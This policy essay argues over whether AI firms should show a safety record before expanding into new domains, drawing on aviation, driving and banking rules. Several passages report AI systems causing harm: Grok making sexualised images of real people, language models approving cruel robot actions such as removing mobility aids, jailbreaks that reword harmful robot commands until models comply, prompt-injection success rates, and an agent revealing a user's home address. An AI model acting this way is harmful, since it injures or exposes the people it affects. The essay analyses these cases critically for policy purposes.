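xAI had considered sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) before the crisis and rated the risk of Grok occasionally producing them as "low". It didn't assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to use existing functions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because @Grok posts its images in public threads, while the other versions show them only to the user unless that person shares them. X, for its part, had assessed Aurora but didn't add Grok Imagine until March 2026. None of X's three annual risk reports to the EU covered Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test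 for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

An assessment required only for new models would have covered neither the public account nor the December button. The danger changed with who could easily use the tool, whose pictures they could use it on, and who would see the result.

In June 2026, the Canadian regulator found that both companies had broken privacy law and recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits. The regulator couldn't compel them, and its head called for powers to fine companies and issue orders. British and EU investigations opened in January were still unresolved in the autumn. Ofcom, the British media regulator, couldn't investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app because of how the law treats chatbots.

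### Sora

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025. It hoped to draw some attention and advertising away from TikTok and similar apps, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). ChatGPT already refused to write sexual material about real people, but it would write a comic scene about a dead celebrity, which few readers would mistake for a record of real events. A lifelike video of the same scene can deceive strangers and distress the celebrity's family, so ChatGPT's rules were a poor guide to what Sora should allow.

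For living people, Sora started with much stricter controls than Grok. Users could put someone in a video only if that person had recorded themselves and given those users permission. But OpenAI made an exception for historical figures, and users produced crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. About two weeks after launch, OpenAI stopped these videos at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased people opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston also appeared in videos without his consent, and OpenAI tightened its controls after he and his union objected. Ordinary people may not know that a video of them exists, let alone be able to get a company's attention as quickly as an estate or a union can.

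In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website were to shut on 26 April, and outside developers were to lose access on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power, of which Sora used a great deal, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains. The company didn't give safety as the reason. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports that the app had also fallen out of the 100 most popular on Apple's US store by January.

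Closing the Sora app prevents new videos but doesn't remove copies that people have already shared. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for people harmed by the videos.

### GPT-4o's voice mode

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, ChatGPT's users at first got only its text and image abilities. Accounts of the dispute over the model's one week of safety tests often focus on voice because OpenAI demonstrated the model's speech at the launch. OpenAI delayed the new voice mode, gave it to a small group of subscribers in late July and opened it to the rest that autumn. During testing, the model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice. OpenAI restricted it to a few approved voices and added a check that stopped it if it used another.

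People who only typed to ChatGPT therefore got the new model immediately, without the months of extra protection that people who wanted the new feature had. If one week was too short, existing users bore most of the risk. A staged release of a new feature does little to protect them if the company has already put the underlying model into the old product.

### When an error becomes a movement

In many robots that use a language model, the model decides what to do and separate software moves the joints. The model may choose a harmful action, such as taking away someone's walking stick, or the robot may carry out a sensible action with too much force. Training the model to refuse bad requests can help only with the first kind of error.

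A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely than a chatbot, which can usually refuse to answer, or a factory arm bolted to the floor, which can usually lock in place. The robot has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly five metres. A child standing nearby may not know to move away, and although a company can delete a bad image from its own site, nobody can undo an injury.

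Hundt and colleagues' *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested the first kind of error. The researchers gave language models written versions of robot tasks, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, what expression to show them or whom to rescue. The models treated people differently according to traits such as ethnicity, religion and disability. The researchers also asked the models whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's mobility aid.

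That failure helps explain why a model that is safe in chat may not be safe in other domains. The instruction "Move the wheelchair to the hall" sounds harmless, but carrying it out may be cruel, depending on who needs the wheelchair. The browser agents in the *SEAM* tests had a similar problem with hazards that appeared only on the screen.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) tested real robots, including a commercially available robot dog. An automated attacker reworded harmful commands until the model accepted them, often with a 100% success rate. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so their failure rates may not apply to current robots. They also don't cover the second kind of error, in which a robot uses too much force while following a harmless command.

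### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure is a US company that makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in November 2025 in a case that centers on the robots' physical force. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

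Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, about 15 times its value in early 2024. According to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court.

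A machine can be strong enough to break a skull and still be acceptably safe, as cars and factory arms are when they are kept away from people or their speed is limited. What protections Figure had therefore matters more than the robot's strength, and the lawsuit may bring out internal test results that show what they were. Figure's two markets, factories and homes, may also need different protections. A factory can train its workers and fence off a robot, but a family can't keep a household robot away from everyone who lives there. In October 2025, weeks after Gruendel's dismissal, Figure introduced a robot designed for household chores.

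### Standards for walking robots

Factories were using self-balancing robots before any international safety standard covered them. ISO, which sets many international technical standards, accepted a proposal to write one for these robots. According to the proposal, the existing standard for industrial robots didn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excluded machines that must actively keep their balance.

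Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. By mid-2026, a committee was reviewing a draft from ISO. The draft covers only industrial settings, so homes will lack an equivalent standard even if the work finishes on time in 2028. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing rules also overlook untrained users and people's emotional reactions to humanlike machines.

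Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* reports that China already has a national standard for humanoids, which focuses on the robot's intelligence, whereas North America certifies the workspace. Certifying a workspace makes sense in a factory, where managers control the layout and who comes in, but is much less useful in a home, where a toy on the stairs can change the hazard from one hour to the next.

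*International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out that buyers of humanoid robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. Buyers have little evidence to judge that risk, because humanoids are still rare compared with chatbots or cars and no maker appears to publish injuries per hour of use.

Even a record with no injuries would so far be weak evidence of safety. If ten robots each worked 2,000 hours without hurting anyone, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 150 injuries per million hours. At that rate, 100,000 household robots each running 500 hours a year would injure 7,500 people annually. This estimate assumes that homes are no more dangerous than the place where the ten robots worked.

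### Did the older products become less safe?

X harmed its existing users when it connected Grok to its social network and let it post in threads. People had shared photos on X for years before it had a built-in tool that let strangers digitally undress them. No one has published rates of image abuse on X before and after the change, but an increase on this scale is hard to explain without the new tool.

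Grok's written chat shows no similar sign of damage. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, the chatbot complied with almost none of the harmful requests, compared with 5% to 7% in November. Grok did worse as an agent, with prompt injection succeeding in 33% of tests, up from between 1% and 5%. The model had changed in many ways by then, so the image launch may not have affected either result.

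Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have covered chat, agents and images at once. But it would have been too small even for the chatbot alone, since Grok had tens of millions of users by the end of that year.

OpenAI closed the Sora app partly to free staff and computing power, which confirms that Sora had been competing with the company's other products for both. It is unknown whether ChatGPT's safety work lost resources as a result. OpenAI also dropped its plans to put video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), so most of Sora's hazards stayed in a separate app. The allegations against Figure concern the safety of its robots, and provide no evidence that its move into homes made its factory robots more dangerous.

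## Transport and banking rules that tie growth to a record

US regulators tie growth to a track record in aviation, driving, trucking and banking, though in some cases only after a failure. No rule required xAI or Figure to show a safety record before they entered a new domain.

| Rule | What regulators look at | Who checks | What they hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS, for twin-engine jets | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Routes far from an airport |
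| California's permits for driverless vehicles | Test miles, reported failures and a written safety argument | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sometimes with outside experts | Driverless testing, then public service, then new conditions |
| Boeing 737 MAX cap | Six indicators of factory quality | FAA | Production above a monthly limit |
| Wells Fargo cap | Management and risk controls | Federal Reserve, with an outside reviewer | Growth in total assets |
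| Entry rules for trucking firms | Safety paperwork and roadside inspections | Federal and state auditors | Permanent registration |

### How ETOPS grew

A twin-engine jet that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the remaining one. ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations, limits how long that may take. A jet with 120-minute approval must stay within two hours of a suitable airport at its one-engine cruising speed.

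In 1953, US regulators limited aircraft with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of flying time from an airport, according to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). DeSantis (2013) reports in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* that piston engines of the time failed about once every 4,000 flight hours. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft from the limit in 1964. Twin-engine aircraft were still subject to it and had to take indirect routes across the Atlantic to stay near airports in Greenland and Iceland, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

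The FAA first relaxed the limit for twin-engine planes in 1977, allowing 75 minutes on routes to the Caribbean, where airports were plentiful and the weather was mild. It was much less willing to relax it for the Atlantic. Boeing began pressing for a change in 1980, and the FAA's head, Lynn Helms, told the company it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. Helms later explained that he doubted one engine could also power the de-icing, hydraulics and electronics of a damaged aircraft, which worried him more than engine reliability.

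In February 1985, TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute limit, with 11 FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings. That June, the FAA published conditions for 120 minutes. In December 1988 it added conditions for 180 minutes, which normally included a year of service at 120. Both sets of conditions were guidance for granting exceptions until the FAA (2007) turned them into regulations and allowed some flights beyond 180 minutes. The design requirements still reflect Helms's concern and include three independent sources of electrical power.

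### What the engines have to show

FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires an aircraft-engine combination to build up at least 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide. A twin-engine jet adds two engine-hours for every hour it flies. The combination's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must also stay below a limit that gets stricter as the distance grows.

| Approval sought | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns this allows in 250,000 engine-hours |
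|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of them shuts down is about 0.0008, and the chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 12.5 million. At a rate of 0.02 with a three-hour diversion, the figure is one in 52 million. The risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate but only to the diversion time itself, so cutting the rate by about 18% would offset a diversion 50% longer. The FAA requires a 60% cut, which makes losing both engines about four times less likely even with the longer diversion. These figures overstate the danger because most of the flight is closer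 to an airport than the limit allows.

No airline could directly demonstrate a double-failure rate as low as one in 52 million flights, because by the rule of three that would take 156 million flights without one. Single shutdowns are precursors of double failures and are common enough to count. The count is still a rough test. An engine with a true rate of 0.04 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, twice the 180-minute limit, would pass about 7% of the time by having five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 hours, while one with a true rate of 0.01 would pass 96% of the time.

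The manufacturer must also list each shutdown with its cause and show that a fix will prevent a repeat. The FAA makes exceptions if nobody can find the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the rate is already low enough. An engine with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the listed fixes would bring the rate down to 0.02. Airlines that want to use the approval must then make those fixes.

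An airline needs its own approval, separate from the aircraft's, because it could maintain good engines badly. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, an airline normally needed 12 months of experience with the same aircraft and engine before it could fly routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that limit before it could move to 180. The FAA could shorten these periods. GE Aerospace's *CFM56-7-Powered Boeing 737 Receives 180-Minute ETOPS Approval* (1999) reports that Boeing's redesigned 737 got its 120-minute approval in late 1998, less than a year after entering service, and its 180-minute approval the following September. A chart by Boeing (2018) lists 24 months of experience, at least 12 of them at 240 minutes, for the most remote routes, which are more than 240 minutes from an airport.

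The FAA keeps monitoring engine shutdown rates after approval and investigates when they are too high. A fleet of 100 twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day, logs 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten logs 73,000, so a single shutdown raises its rate for the year to 0.014. Airlines worried that they would lose their approval through bad luck, and the FAA promised not to revoke it on the rate alone. If it finds a systematic problem in an airline's operation, it can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

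### The Boeing 777's head start

A rule that requires service experience delays every new aircraft, however good it is. Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 on ocean routes from its first day in service. Twin-engine jets usually needed two years of commercial service before they could fly routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet*, and skipping that wait would help Boeing compete with Airbus.

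In 1994 the FAA agreed to consider tests in place of experience (FAA, 2003), a method that became known as Early ETOPS. The manufacturer must identify the faults that affected its earlier aircraft and show that it has kept them out of the new one. It also tests the whole propulsion system, then takes it apart to look for damage. On test flights, crews practise long diversions with an engine off and other systems failing.

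Boeing tested the 777 over 1,000 flight cycles, including 90 in which United Airlines simulated normal service. Norris reported in Flight International in 1995 that the testing included a three-hour flight on one engine. The FAA granted the aircraft and United 180-minute ETOPS approval at entry into service, while Europe's regulators planned a 120-minute limit, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit*. The Europeans wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before approving the version with General Electric engines for 180 minutes. European operators had to wait a year to apply.

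Comparing the two policies can't settle whether a year of extra caution makes flying safer, because double engine failures are so rare that one would be unlikely in a year under either policy. The best-known test of the American decision came in 2003, when a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. The flight was good evidence that the aircraft could do what Boeing had promised, but it couldn't show how often other 777s would have failed.

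Early ETOPS also depended on decades of experience with jet engines. Boeing could list the faults to design out because they had appeared on earlier aircraft. A manufacturer without that history would have weaker grounds for replacing service experience with tests. The FAA's current rules include a middle route, in which 15,000 engine-hours of service replace one of the test programmes.

### Did ETOPS make flying safer?

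Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. Meanwhile, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

The FAA attributes the improvement in engine reliability to better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced partly to keep their engines within the limits. It has no comparison group, and engines might have improved anyway as materials and computer controls got better. But its explanation is plausible because the shutdown rate covers every aircraft of that type worldwide, including those that always fly near an airport. To get permission for ocean routes, a manufacturer therefore had to make its engines more reliable on short flights too. DeSantis also found that the maintenance practices spread to aircraft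 outside the programme. In this case, the conditions on expansion probably made the older service safer.

DeSantis argues that no ETOPS flight had been lost by 2013 to a danger the rules address. That depends on which dangers he counts. For example, he excludes an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, because faulty speed sensors and pilot error caused the crash. Growth in the number of flights has also offset some of the gain from more reliable engines. Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the chance of two independent failures on a flight to a quarter, but thirty times as many flights would still mean more than seven times as many of these double failures.

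The weakest assumption is that engines fail independently. In 1983, an Air Canada 767 lost both engines because a unit conversion error had left it with half the fuel it needed. In 2001, a twin-engine jet lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak. Both crews glided to a landing. A low engine shutdown rate does not protect against running out of fuel, so the 2007 rule required new designs to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert. ETOPS maintenance programmes also limit work on both engines at once, because the same mistake could disable both.

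Defense Daily pointed out that the official rate also misses cases where crews throttle a troubled engine back to idle without shutting it down. It also cited a report implying that only about one diversion in four stems from an engine problem. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) made the more basic objection that the failure of a single system shouldn't force an aircraft into emergency conditions. A four-engine jet that loses one engine still has three. On this view, a better record could show that a twin's engines are reliable, but the plane would still have only one left after a failure.

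The cost of waiting was mainly financial. According to figures DeSantis cites, a flight from St Louis to Paris cost $56,000 with a 370-seat Boeing 747 and $30,000 with a 190-seat 767. The cost per seat was about the same, but the smaller aircraft could serve routes with too few passengers for a jumbo. He puts the economic effect of ETOPS in the billions of dollars, which suggests that each year of delay was expensive. The FAA estimated that its 2007 rule would cost only $20.9 million over 16 years, but that covers what the rule added to a system already in place.

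### California's rules for driverless vehicles

California has no measure of driverless safety as well understood as engine shutdowns, so its April 2026 rules combine a minimum mileage with a written argument that the vehicle is safe. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer its vehicles to the public. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks and 10,000 for slow vehicles such as campus shuttles. The law firm Covington calculates that a driverless service therefore needs at least 100,000 miles for cars or a million for trucks.

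Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states if the conditions there are the same or comparable. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that comparable places share features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. A truck's miles on a Texas highway may count towards driving on a similar highway in California, but the company has to show that the highways are similar.

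The written argument is a *safety case*, a structured explanation of why a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It must cover equipment failures, hazards that arise even when nothing breaks, cybersecurity, daily operations and risks specific to AI. The DMV asks only for a comprehensive description of the safety case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and long. It can ask for more and bring in outside experts, but when it reads only the description, it relies on the company to describe its weaknesses fairly.

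Seven kinds of change require an amended permit, according to California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For each change, the company must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles across the intended conditions, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The list of seven changes is close to a legal definition of expansion, but it omits fleet size, so a company can add thousands of cars to approved streets without a new application. It also omits software updates, unless they cause one of the listed changes.

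The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Ten cars driving 200 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in less than two weeks. On freeways, they might meet few closed lanes in that time, and the rule doesn't set a minimum number of closures they must handle or a maximum crash rate. The DMV has to be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as Covington notes. That lets officials refuse a company with a good mileage record but a weak safety case, but companies can't know in advance what result would be enough.

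The DMV has improved its reporting requirements. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, even for precautionary or routine reasons, so having careful test drivers made a company look worse. The department concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report collisions, hard braking, and system failures that prevent the vehicle from driving reliably. They must also report when a driverless vehicle gets stuck.

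If something goes wrong, the California DMV can limit how many vehicles a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without suspending the whole permit. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which is the reason it gave for barring Waymo from freeways. To get the limit lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the department decides whether that is enough.

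It is too early to know whether the 2026 rules prevent crashes, because officials are still phasing some of them in. It is also unclear how much the rules will burden companies. Covington expects companies to need extra time for regulatory approval whenever they change their operations. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed legal action, and some state and federal politicians promised to overturn the rules.

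### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Less than three weeks after the accident, the FAA announced it would not let Boeing expand MAX production, which capped output at 38 aircraft a month.

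The FAA limited how many aircraft could be built, whereas ETOPS limits where aircraft can fly. A factory that can't build 38 aircraft a month properly is unlikely to do better at 50. The FAA's reasoning resembled the findings on car plants, where running above capacity was associated with more recalls.

In May 2024, Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan with six measures to track: worker proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent on rework, defects in fuselages from its supplier, unfinished jobs passed down the line, and quality problems found before delivery. These are precursors of a loose panel, as engine shutdowns are of a ditching, but nobody had measured how strongly they predict a loose panel. The FAA did not announce a pass mark for the measures. It also put more of its own inspectors in the factories.

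In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA let Boeing raise 737 MAX production to 42 a month. Boeing planned further increases of about five at a time, at least six months apart. The gap gives problems time to appear before the next increase, though some manufacturing faults take years to cause an accident.

The cap's effect is hard to separate from other factors. For more than a year Boeing built fewer than the permitted 38 aircraft a month, partly because it had slowed its lines to fix quality problems and partly because of a seven-week strike in autumn 2024, so the cap limited production little at first. Once Boeing reached 38 in mid-2025, the difference between 38 and 42 a month amounted to 48 aircraft a year. Any improvement in quality could have come from the inspectors, the slower pace or new management. The cap's clearest effect was to prevent Boeing from speeding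 up to clear late deliveries before the FAA was satisfied.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

The US Federal Reserve used a blunter limit against Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. This was the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since the bank measured and rewarded sales, while honest service was much harder to measure.

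In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It averaged the bank's assets over two quarters so that brief fluctuations wouldn't breach the cap. To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to submit plans for better board oversight and risk control, carry them out, have an outside firm review the result, and then satisfy the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

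The bank still launched several credit cards under the cap, but it had to make room for them. It sold its asset management and student loan businesses, which left managers with less to supervise. So a limit on total size allows a firm to expand into new domains but makes it give something up for each one, which may protect the older products from neglect.

Evidence that customers became safer is mixed. The Federal Reserve concluded that Wells Fargo had met its conditions, and other regulators closed several orders against the bank. But in December 2022, when the bank had been under the cap for nearly five years, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over failures in car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, some of which had continued into that year. The cap may still have made managers fix problems sooner than they otherwise would have, but there is no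 similar bank without a cap to compare it with.

The asset cap greatly limited Wells Fargo's growth. The bank stayed the same size between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while its competitor JPMorgan Chase grew by nearly 60%. The cap also hurt customers, because in 2020 the bank turned away some corporate deposits to stay under it. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve had to exempt emergency loans to small businesses. The cap restricted good lending as well as bad, because total assets had little to do with how staff treated customers.

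### New trucking firms

Trucking rules let a new firm operate while officials check it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration monitors new interstate firms for 18 months and normally audits them within the first 12. Auditors look at records of drivers' licences, working hours, drug testing, vehicle repairs and insurance. A firm fails automatically for any of 16 serious violations, such as having no drug testing programme. It then typically has 60 days to correct the problem before it loses its registration.

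Most new firms are too small for a crash count to be useful, which is a reason to audit their paperwork instead. A firm with five trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year covers 750,000 miles in 18 months. At roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles, about 99% of such firms would have no fatal crashes in that time. Even a firm ten times as dangerous would have none about 90% of the time.

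The arrangement costs firms little because their trucks keep earning money. But it barely limits growth, since a firm can buy more trucks before its audit, and other road users bear the risk in its first months. Some owners have closed a firm with a bad record and paid to register again under a new name, so the record no longer limited them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that 18% of new applicants with signs of being such "chameleon carriers" were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

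### What makes a gate workable

ETOPS is arguably the most successful of the five rules, largely because of circumstances the others lack. Airlines could gather the evidence they needed without taking the risk the rule was meant to prevent. Engines wear in much the same way over Kansas as over the Atlantic, so hours flown near airports counted towards approval for flights far from them. California partly solves the same problem with safety drivers, who make it less dangerous to gather miles in the new domain itself. Where the old domain is a poor guide to the new one and nobody can test the new one safely, requiring a safety record before expansion amounts to banning expansion.

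The measure regulators use also needs a known link to the harm they fear. A twin-engine plane comes down if both engines shut down at once, and that risk is simple to calculate from the rate of single shutdowns as long as the failures are independent. No comparable formula links miles of test driving to deaths, or a bank's committee structure to fake accounts. In those cases officials have to use judgement, and the firm's progress depends on persuading them.

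A published pass mark shows companies what to aim for, but it also gives them a reason to try to change what counts. Engine makers knew the rate they had to reach and could invest in reaching it, while Wells Fargo spent seven years working towards a standard that only the Federal Reserve could declare met. Many of the airlines and manufacturers that commented on the 2007 rule wanted fewer events to count as shutdowns, or weaker consequences for exceeding the limit. The FAA compromised by setting a firm rate for entry and investigating before acting if an airline later exceeded the limit. This keeps the incentive without punishing a small airline for one unlucky flight.

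Someone outside the firm must be able to check the evidence. The crew, the airline and the manufacturers all have evidence of an engine shutdown, so several organisations would have to help hide one. Factory quality is easier to hide, and before the panel blew out the FAA had relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work. Inspections are also useful only if their findings can slow the firm down in time. The FAA's early findings at ValuJet did not.

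Any rule that ties growth to a record has to define what the record applies to. ETOPS keeps one record for a specific combination of aircraft and engine and another for the airline. This works because an engine design stays largely the same for years, and the manufacturer has to document its fixes. But a new component can cause problems that the record doesn't cover, as DeSantis's article describes. Although Boeing designed its 787 for ETOPS from the start, regulators grounded it in 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries. Hours flown on earlier engines could not have revealed a fault in this new kind of battery.

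The harm from waiting also depends on what people use in the meantime. When ETOPS kept passengers off twin-engine jets, they could still cross the Atlantic on aircraft with three or four engines, so the delay cost money but probably caused no deaths. An equally long delay for driverless taxis could lead to deaths if the taxis are safer than the human drivers they would usually replace.

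## Whether AI rules should require a safety record first

Before an airline can fly twin-engine jets on remote ocean routes, regulators look at how reliably the engines have run elsewhere. The main AI laws in Europe and California have no equivalent requirement. They regulate dangerous models and uses, but a company with a poor safety record in one domain can enter another on the same terms as a company with a good one.

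### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act covers some changes of domain. Its strictest duties, which are being phased in, apply to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which means a change in the system's intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects its compliance. A business that adapts someone else's general chatbot to screen applicants takes on these duties itself.

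The assessment concerns the new use, so it doesn't require a good safety record in the old one. Many expansions also fall outside the list of high-risk uses. A chatbot that starts answering email and doing the shopping has entered a new domain, but neither task is on the list.

Companies that make general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must study the most severe risks of their most capable models and normally bring in outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has been through the process. A new model qualifies only if it creates no materially different ways for the harm to happen, scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and has no known differences, including in the tools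 it can use, that would foreseeably raise the risk.

This is the closest current AI rules come to easing requirements on the basis of a safety record. But the record consists of assessments of the earlier model and doesn't measure harm in use. It can qualify the next model for a lighter check, but not for entry to a new domain.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each large developer must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report some incidents to the state. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York generally define these incidents by actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, but also include some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

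Those definitions leave out most of what a safety record for agents would contain. For example, they don't cover Meta's Muse giving a stranger a user's home address, because nobody died and no property was lost. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to publish how many hours their agents run, so even a complete list of incidents wouldn't yield an incident rate.

Federal officials have been stopping some releases even though no statute sets the criteria for doing so. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company whose release is stopped this way can't know what evidence would get it allowed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has also given leading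 developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Federal AI policy also covers some domains much more than others. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills and other documents on AI. Finance and health care got relatively little coverage, although experts rated both as highly vulnerable. The documents rarely covered the risks of agents interacting with one another. Older laws that don't mention AI may fill some of these gaps, but a company that expands from chat into teams of agents is entering an area that federal policy has barely addressed.

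### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals and describe no rule in any of them that would make entry into a new domain depend on the safety record in existing ones. The last column below lists whether a regulator could add such a rule, as inferred from their description.

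| Proposal | What a model needs before release | Who tests it | Room for a record requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations | Little |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator's approval | Independent organisations | Possibly, as a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Compliance with government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Possibly, in the standards |

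The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. This resembles the adjustable cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, except that the cap limits how widely people use AI models, not what the models can do. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, whereas Dots went from their first subscribers to everyone on OpenAI's $20 plan in about two months.

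One of the legislation's sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, wants companies to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use", according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That homework means tests and plans, and a company could do all of it well and still have a product on the market that was hurting people.

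The proposals also tie their requirements to models, and companies can expand into new domains without releasing a new one. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which required a public report on capabilities and risks whenever a developer deployed a "new or substantially modified" model. OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. The bill gave the regulator 180 days to write the criteria that would have determined whether connecting an existing model to more than 4,000 apps is a substantial modification.

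The July version also let the government suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one. Each order had to state the conditions for lifting it, much as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. But the government could use this power only if there was an imminent risk that a single incident of certain kinds would cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The millions of sexualised images that Grok made would not have met that test.

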